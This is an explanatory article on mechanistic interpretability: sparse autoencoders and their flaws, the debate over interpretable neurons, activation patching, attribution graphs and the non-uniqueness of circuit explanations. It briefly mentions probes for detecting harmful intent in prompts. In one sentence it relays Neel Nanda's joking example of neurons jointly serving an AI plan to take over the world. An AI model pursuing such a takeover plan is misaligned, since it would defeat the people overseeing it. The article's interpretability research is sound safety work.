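x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, m is the number of features, and W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are the parameters learned in training. The columns of W_d are what *Methodological disaster zone* calls a dictionary of candidate feature directions. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, the second penalises active features, and λ controls the balance between them. Some later versions drop the second part and keep only the k strongest features.

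An SAE could recover the three features in the example above. If it uses d1, d2 and d3 as both its encoder and decoder directions, and the b terms are zero, then activations of (1, 0) produce f = (1, 0, 0), and the decoder reconstructs (1, 0) exactly.

For a while, the method seemed to find the units a network computes with. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2024) extracted interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures.

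### What the dictionaries get wrong

An SAE's rebuilt activations differ from the originals. In the three-feature example, two active features produce f = (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the decoder rebuilds the activations at half their original size. The penalty on active features also adds error. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a single active feature is lower at a strength of 0.95 than at the correct value of 1.

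Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much such errors matter in real models. Replacing one layer's activations with the best SAE reconstructions of the time usually made a language model about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate appeared in a forum comment and relied on extrapolating scaling laws, but it illustrates how an increase in loss that looks small when reported can undo much of what training achieved. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers at once, which can make the damage worse.

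The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A larger SAE often replaces one feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for cars, while a larger one might have separate features for taxis and racing cars. Neither is wrong, but a researcher would get a different list of the network's units from each. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes that SAE features are underdetermined, because they are not the only way to decompose the activations.

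Absorption is a more troublesome form of splitting. Suppose a network has one direction for words that begin with s and a perpendicular one for the word "short". The natural dictionary would have a feature for each, and both would be active at strength 1 on "short", for a total penalty of 2λ. An SAE can rebuild the same activations with a single feature that points midway between the two directions. That feature needs a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the feature for "begins with s" is inactive on "short". A researcher who had checked that feature on dozens of other words would have no reason to expect the exception. Chanin and colleagues described absorption in 2024 and found that changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not solve it.

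The features an SAE learns also depend on where training starts. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, shared only about 30% of their features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a similar problem in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, compared with 22,000, or about 2%, in a dictionary of a million. Features without a match accounted for about 70% of feature activity in the smaller dictionary and 86% in the larger one, so the disagreement went well beyond rarely active features.

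Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers whose parameters were still random and found that the features scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained transformers. Even a random network represents different words somewhat differently, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. An interpretable feature may therefore reflect patterns in the text without showing what the network learned to do with it.

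### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. The team had tested whether SAE features helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts absent from the training examples. Its baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results.

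The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe limited to one SAE feature failed to fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, a probe did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent.

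Other comparisons had similar results. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), who found that SAEs did not beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 classification tasks. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. SAEs were attractive partly because they might find something nobody had thought to label, and the detection tests don't measure that ability.

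The decision didn't end work on SAEs, even at the company. Google DeepMind (2025) released a new set of open interpretability tools that December. Its example was a model that talks like a pirate when someone activates a set of pirate features. Neuronpedia, a website where people can browse features, lists SAEs for recent models including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5. But researchers had lost their early confidence. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the field as "confused and miserable" by 2024 and 2025, in part because features that had looked precise turned out to be vague. For example, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring passage.

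### Neurons come back

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from MLP neurons were as sparse as those built from learned SAE features. If the learned features had been much better units than neurons, their circuits should have been much simpler.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then found that many transcoder features have input and output directions that both closely match those of a single neuron. They called these neuron features. In the later layers of 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features typically accounted for around half of all feature activity. They also tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different seed. The other features varied more between runs and had moved less from their random starting values.

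The transcoders contained concepts that the neurons lacked. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching transcoder feature and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the passage that activated each one most. The transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. But the transcoder having a feature for a phrase doesn't show that the model uses it. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons and trained a small correction to the neurons' combined output. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original than transcoders did, although the transcoders rebuilt the MLP's output more accurately. Some of what transcoders capture seems to make no difference to what the model does.

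### The claim that networks are already clean

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026. He works at Goodfire, which sells an interpretability platform, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). He calls the essay a working hypothesis. Its main claim is that networks group related things in a neuron rather than unrelated ones, so researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them.

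Cammarata began with the cat-and-car neuron. After a few seconds of asking what single thing it might detect, he decided that it was a V shape, since a cat's face is pointed and so is the front of a car seen at an angle. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. These further cases are stronger evidence than the first two, because it is easy to invent a common theme for any two pictures, and we wouldn't expect a neuron for "cats or cars" to respond to a flame. The original observation is still true under the new account, and Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

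He blames much of the remaining mess in InceptionV1 on its design. When he trained a version with newer architectural improvements, on the same data and at the same size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Training choices can also affect how easy a language model's neurons are to interpret. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) allowed only the strongest neurons in each layer to stay active. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 neurons and used them to pick out which passages activated each one. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This was 43% better than for a conventional network with the same loss.

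Cammarata estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described earlier have no negative activations, but most current language models use gated neurons. A gated neuron computes two sums from its inputs, g and u, and multiplies them:

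a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If g is 3, then u = 2 gives an activation of about 5.7 and u = −2 gives about −5.7. If g is −3, the activation is close to zero either way. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed that strong positive and strong negative activations come from nearly perpendicular input directions, which is a good reason to interpret them separately.

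However, counting poles separately makes neurons look more selective. In the example with three features and two neurons, the first neuron's positive pole responds only to feature 1, the second neuron's positive pole only to feature 2, and the second neuron's negative pole only to feature 3. Three of the four poles respond to a single feature, even though the layer is in superposition by construction. So a high share of single-feature poles can't rule out superposition, although 90% would be surprising if a typical neuron were mixing hundreds of unrelated features.

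Cammarata explains most of the apparent exceptions as recursive generalization. During training, a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call them unrelated. Another neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Base64 strings (text in a computer encoding) and some Bengali. In a passage quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, Cammarata says that when he decoded the Base64 strings, he found they contained "pr" words.

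### Where to draw the line

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be before an auditor stops counting it. One neuron in his sample responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Whether it has one job or three depends on the auditor's threshold and how broadly the auditor defines a job. When he looked only at strong activations, in small samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against treating any such score as precise.

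Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests support his caution. They measured how easily the passages that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the test used only the passages with the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when it used passages sampled from the whole range.

Mowshowitz points out that the jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison, since the models and the measures both changed. A fairer comparison uses the same model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one main meaning" could easily change the result by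 more.

### Testing neurons in one large model

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token.

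They first switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call this effect modest, but it might not be so modest by Bushnaq's standard. If loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the computing power used in training, a model with 2.9% more loss would match one trained with a little over half the computing power. The result is still far better than those of the early SAEs, and the test changed every layer at once.

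To find out what the strong activations do, the researchers then traced which earlier neurons produced each one and which later neurons used it. They grouped activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Because the grouping depends on what a neuron does in the network, two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the network processes them similarly.

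In the last set of tests, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which other tests then used for prediction:

- Given a description, a judge model could tell whether the neuron would be active in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.
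- From the descriptions alone, a model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of these because random text is an easy comparison. A judge with the vague description "American places" would probably do well on the Colorado neuron. Repairing the damage is much harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates on each token. It also tests the description by intervention. But it covers only strong activations, where the descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

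### What the critics dispute

Some early reactions were ecstatic. An OpenAI employee wrote that people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. But Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reports. He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

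The loose definition makes the claim hard to test. In another passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata writes that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron". He may be right, as the encoded "pr" words suggest. But if every apparent mixture can count as a theme that nobody has found yet, no neuron could be evidence against him. The remedy is a control like the one SAEs did poorly on, in which the same auditors, using the same rules, look for single jobs in the neurons of an untrained network. Tigges and colleagues included random directions as a baseline in their tests, but the 90% comes from Cammarata's separate audit.

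*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a narrower definition that is easier to test. It considered both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the model's output. In the cases sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't establish how many neurons add different concepts on different occasions. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire's 2025 funding round, so the work isn't entirely independent.

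Neurons share some of the practical shortcomings that disappointed users of SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* looks for units that explain a model's activations accurately and stay stable when the text changes. It rejects both neurons and learned features because neither fully met both requirements.

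Nanda's other objection, as reported by Hindustan Times, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without ever being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In his joking example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. A list giving each neuron one accurate label would not rule out such a combined role. Incompleteness can also be a problem in practice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand than explanations based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

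### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The report is the group's first post on the LessWrong forum, and it should carry less weight than a result that others have checked.

The group allowed each model's loss to rise by 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep for each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use every neuron in every layer. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was about twenty times as high.

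| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of neurons kept excludes the shared expert, a part of each layer that is always on and that Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. Including it raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if a single ranking covers all the neurons.

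Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, but each one receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, the group sorted the same tokens into clusters with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

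None of this tests whether the neurons are readable, and the group plans a separate study of the 90% claim. Even if they are readable, describing the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take nearly three million words, at ten words per neuron. Most questions about an answer would involve far fewer neurons, and researchers could reuse each description, so this total does not rule out the approach. But readable neurons would not remove the problem of length that Hendrycks and Hiscott raised.

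Researchers would still have to find the relevant neurons and work out how they act together. The pilot study *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) chose its candidates mainly by how much each neuron mattered individually, and acknowledges that this may miss neurons that matter only in combination. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that together do base-10 addition, both in arithmetic and in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The neurons fall into groups that follow waves of different periods, much like those in the small modular addition network. A label on any one neuron would give its period but would not show how the group adds.

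## Tracing the steps between units and checking the account

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the cycle researchers usually follow to find out how a network's units act together. They propose what each part does and test the proposal, often by intervening on the network. If the test fails, they revise their choice of parts or the proposal and try again.

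### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

The standard intervention is activation patching. A researcher runs a network on two similar prompts and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other. For example, these two prompts differ by one name:

- When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to
- When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to

The first should continue with "Mary" and the second with "John". The test has four steps:

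1. Run the network on the first prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the second prompt and record how strongly it favours one name over the other.
3. Run the second prompt again, but overwrite one activation, or one group of activations, with the saved values. Let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the output for the first prompt.

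Before a network converts its results into probabilities, it gives each possible next token a score. Let D be the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", and suppose that D is 3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. If copying the output of one attention head raises D from −3 to 1, the copy has restored

(1 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4/6

or about 67% of the difference. The head probably carries much of the information about which name comes up twice. If the copy had changed nothing, the head might be irrelevant, or another part of the network might have outweighed it.

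*MicroLens* (2026) applied a similar test to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. When the researchers replaced the whole internal state at a country's name with the state from a prompt about another country, the model gave the other country's capital in 99% of cases. The same kind of replacement worked for 95% of questions about which company makes a product. Changing the state along a single direction worked for at most 73% of the capital questions and 45% of the company questions, and random changes of the same size almost never worked.

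Copying a whole state is an easy test to pass, because replacing everything the model has computed at the word "France" with everything it computes at "Japan" is close to replacing the word itself. The result shows where the information is at that stage, but not how the model represents the information or what it does with it next.

Researchers can test a connection between two parts with a variant called path patching. They copy only what one head contributes to the input of another and leave every other route unchanged. If the output still changes, the first head affects the answer through the second.

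### A circuit in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the ones about Mary and John. They found three main steps in the first sentence:

1. At the second "John", some attention heads detect that the name has appeared before.
2. At the last word of the prompt, other heads pick up this information and make later heads pay less attention to "John".
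3. A last group, the name movers, attends to the remaining name and copies "Mary" to the output.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with averages, the circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 that such scores can change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to switch off the rest of the network. The circuit explains only one sentence pattern in a model from 2019.

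The 2023 study of Chinchilla tested whether the same approach would work on a model more than 500 times as large. Lieberum and colleagues limited their study to how the model outputs the right letter for a multiple-choice question when it already knows the answer. Activation patching led them to a small set of heads and MLPs without much trouble, but working out what those parts did was harder. Some of the heads attended to the correct letter, and they seemed to find it by its place in the list, such as third. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did.

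### How an attribution graph works

With patching, a researcher has to choose what to copy, which is hard without some idea of the mechanism. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that starts from the network's activity on one prompt and produces a diagram of the steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

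The researchers first build a replacement model, which keeps the attention steps of the original but replaces its MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

On its own, the replacement model is a rough copy of the original. Ameisen and colleagues tested a replacement for a smaller, 18-layer language model on prompts that the original completed correctly but without great confidence. The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases.

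To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer and token. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns (how much each token draws on each of the others) and the factors it uses to rescale the residual stream. With these changes, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

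The attribution graph is a diagram of this corrected model. Its nodes are the tokens in the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another, which is the activation of the source, a, times a weight, w. The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming edges:

h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Suppose a feature for Texas receives 4 from a feature for Dallas, 2 from a feature for "state" and −1 from an error term. Its total input is 5, and the graph shows the source of each part, though nobody can interpret the error term. The parts can be added only because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are held fixed. In the original model, changing the Dallas feature could change those too.

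Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers remove the nodes and edges that affect the output least. This makes the graph less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, where 1 would mean that no influence came from error terms or removed nodes, while a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The researchers then group related features by hand, which makes the diagram readable but also makes it depend partly on their judgement.

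### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Asking about other cities wouldn't easily show which method it uses, since both can give the right answers.

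In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which makes the model more likely to output the name of a capital. The Texas and "say a capital" groups then activate features that promote "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing the original. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activation:

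- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital". The model named the capital of another state.
- Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features mostly unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most direct test of the intermediate step, the researchers took features for California from a similar prompt about Oakland. They left the word "Dallas" in the original prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". They also substituted features for places that are not US states. Some of these had to be activated more strongly, which suggests that they fit the mechanism less well.

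These tests are good evidence that the model uses an internal step for the state. But the graph also has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features. So the model also takes the shortcut, and the account "it works out the state and then looks up the capital" is true but incomplete.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. This is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, so we can't infer from it how often the method would work on ordinary requests. They add that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

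Some of the failures occur because the method holds parts of the model's computation fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model in what year the Second World War ended and gave it three options, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active on the correct option, but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct. That step depended on attention patterns, which the graph takes as given.

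In other cases, the error terms hide the important steps. The model refused a request for malware written in oddly scrambled text, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Scrambled text is unlike most of what the transcoder saw in training, so the method may fail most often on unusual prompts, which are often the ones safety researchers most want to explain.

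A graph also normally shows only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. The researchers found features that represent being unable to answer a question. These features are active by default, and the names of famous people suppress them. Explaining why the model answered a question about a famous person requires explaining why these features were off.

Ameisen and colleagues checked more broadly how well the graphs predicted the effects of interventions on the original model. For pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching off the earlier feature. Predictions were fairly good one layer after a change and got much worse over many layers. The tests in the case studies were also lenient, because the researchers changed whole groups of features, usually chose the layers where the change had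 the greatest effect, and checked mainly whether the result went in the expected direction.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available that May for other groups to use on open models. Five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, later published joint replications and extensions on Neuronpedia.

### Circuits from neurons and sparse weights

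In November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published neuron circuits that need no transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model used a singular or plural verb. The researchers also repeated the test with cities and capitals, and found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state. They could change the capital the model named by changing these neurons. The intermediate step appears in a second model with a different choice of units, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

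The same month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained models to be easier to take apart, rather than taking apart an ordinary model. During training, they set most parameters to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss.

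One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double. In an early layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another registers which kind it is. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A reader can check every connection in this account.

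Gao and colleagues say that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. They had also not scaled these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They report early attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, but for now the cleanest circuits come from models that are too inefficient for practical use.

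### Editing the structure of an input

Many tasks depend on how the parts of an input fit together, so a list of active features isn't enough to explain how a network does them. If a network represented "4 − 7" by adding up a direction for each number and one for the minus sign, it would represent "7 − 4" the same way. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used a method called DISCOVER to test whether networks solve this problem by combining each item (the filler) with its position (the role).

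A small example shows how this works. Let each number stand for itself, and let the first position have the direction (1, 1) and the second (1, −1). Then

4 − 7 becomes 4 × (1, 1) + 7 × (1, −1) = (11, −3)

7 − 4 becomes 7 × (1, 1) + 4 × (1, −1) = (11, 3)

The pair (11, −3) encodes "4 then 7", although neither number appears in it, and we can edit what it encodes. To change the 7 into a 5, we subtract 7 × (1, −1) and add 5 × (1, −1). The result, (9, −1), represents "4 then 5". In DISCOVER, the fillers and roles are longer lists of numbers, which the method learns by imitating the network's internal states.

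McCoy and colleagues applied it to GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. At every layer, they replaced the model's representations of the input with ones calculated from their formula. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

They then edited parts of the model's actual representations. With the input −2 + 3 × −4, they changed the 3 to an 8, and the output changed from −14 to −34. With a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists without changing the prompt. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the answer that fitted the edit 90.3% of the time on average.

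This is one of the strongest demonstrations so far that researchers can find structure inside a large model and use it to make precise changes. But it describes what the model represents, not how the model builds those representations or calculates an answer from them. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather instead of studying how feathers grow. The researchers also had to supply the possible roles, such as "subject" or "adjective describing the object", and they chose tasks where these were easy to guess. Listing the possible roles for a request for medical advice would be much harder.

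### Mechanisms spread over many tokens

The edits also showed how widely a model can spread information. When McCoy and colleagues changed only the representation of the word they wanted to edit, replacing one item with another usually worked almost as well as the full edit. Moving an item to a new position worked much less well, because later words also carried information about the sentence's structure. In such cases, patching one token at a time can make every token look unimportant.

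Important steps can also occur in unexpected places. Lindsey and colleagues studied a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" and whose second ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Modifying these features there changed the poem's last word, but doing so at other tokens had no effect. Someone who examined only the token just before "rabbit" would have missed the plan. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they studied. They don't know whether the model didn't plan in the rest or the transcoder lacked the right features.

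Each attribution graph explains a single output token, so longer answers take more work to explain. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. At that rate, studying a graph for every token in a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. Many tokens would not be worth explaining, but a researcher has to work out which ones are, and an important decision by the model may not correspond to any single token.

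### Parts that compensate for one another

Removing part of a network can help show what that part does, but the rest of the network may respond to the removal. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, began to copy the name instead.

McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that this also happens between whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. When they disabled one attention layer, a later one often made up for part of the lost effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors redundancy, can't explain this, because the model was trained without it.

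Some compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a spare part. Networks rescale the residual stream before using it, and a simplified version of this step divides the stream by its length. Suppose one component contributes 3 in one direction and another contributes 4 in a perpendicular direction. The total has length 5, so the second contribution becomes 0.8 after rescaling. If a researcher removes the first component, the total has length 4 and the second contribution becomes 1, a quarter larger than before, although the component that produces it hasn't changed. Rushing and Nanda estimated in 2024 that this effect could repair up to 30% of the direct damage from removing an attention head.

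A removal experiment therefore measures how well the network does without a part, after later parts have reacted to its absence. This can differ greatly from what the part contributed to the original answer. Researchers can estimate that contribution by holding later parts fixed, as attribution graphs partly do, but they then learn less about what would happen if someone changed the model, so a full explanation needs both measurements.

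### Different accounts that fit equally well

Even if a researcher gets past all these difficulties and has an account that passes its tests, a different account might have passed them too. Network A, the small network described earlier that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, is an example. The earlier explanation was that h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 cancels the count if it is more than one. But one could also say that h1 registers whether at least one input is on, h2 registers whether both are, and the output is on if only the first is true.

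The second explanation involves no counting. If a researcher copies h1 or h2 between any two of the four original inputs and treats any output above 0.5 as "on", both explanations correctly predict every result.

Méloux and colleagues studied this problem systematically in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They used networks that compute simple logical functions like this one and are small enough for a computer to list all the possible explanations. They tried the field's two main strategies: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with a proposed algorithm and then looking for the parts of the network that carry it out.

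Neither strategy led to a unique answer. Several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal states, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network. Large networks, trained on far more varied data, might allow fewer explanations. But nobody can check this by listing all the possibilities for a large network, which also contains many more candidate circuits.

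Explanations of the same behavior in a real model have already shown some disagreement. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues worked out a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a range of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied attribution graphs to the same model and task. The graphs contained relevant, interpretable features, including some for whether a number is odd or even, but the mechanism they showed differed in some ways from the earlier circuit. The two accounts might describe different aspects of the same mechanism, or one might be partly wrong.

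### Mappings that do the work themselves

To test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm, researchers need a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. For example, they might propose that a direction in layer 10 represents "the name that appears twice". They then change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes as it would if the network followed the algorithm.

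Most studies use linear mappings, but the theory behind these tests doesn't require them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping is unrestricted and some fairly mild assumptions hold. This is possible because different inputs usually leave at least slightly different internal states. A powerful enough mapping can use the state to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and choose a new state that produces the required output.

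They also showed this in practice with the task about Mary and John. They took language models with random parameters, which could not do the task, and fitted flexible mappings from them to the algorithm. The models then passed the tests with 100% accuracy. Because the networks had learned nothing, this success came from the mappings.

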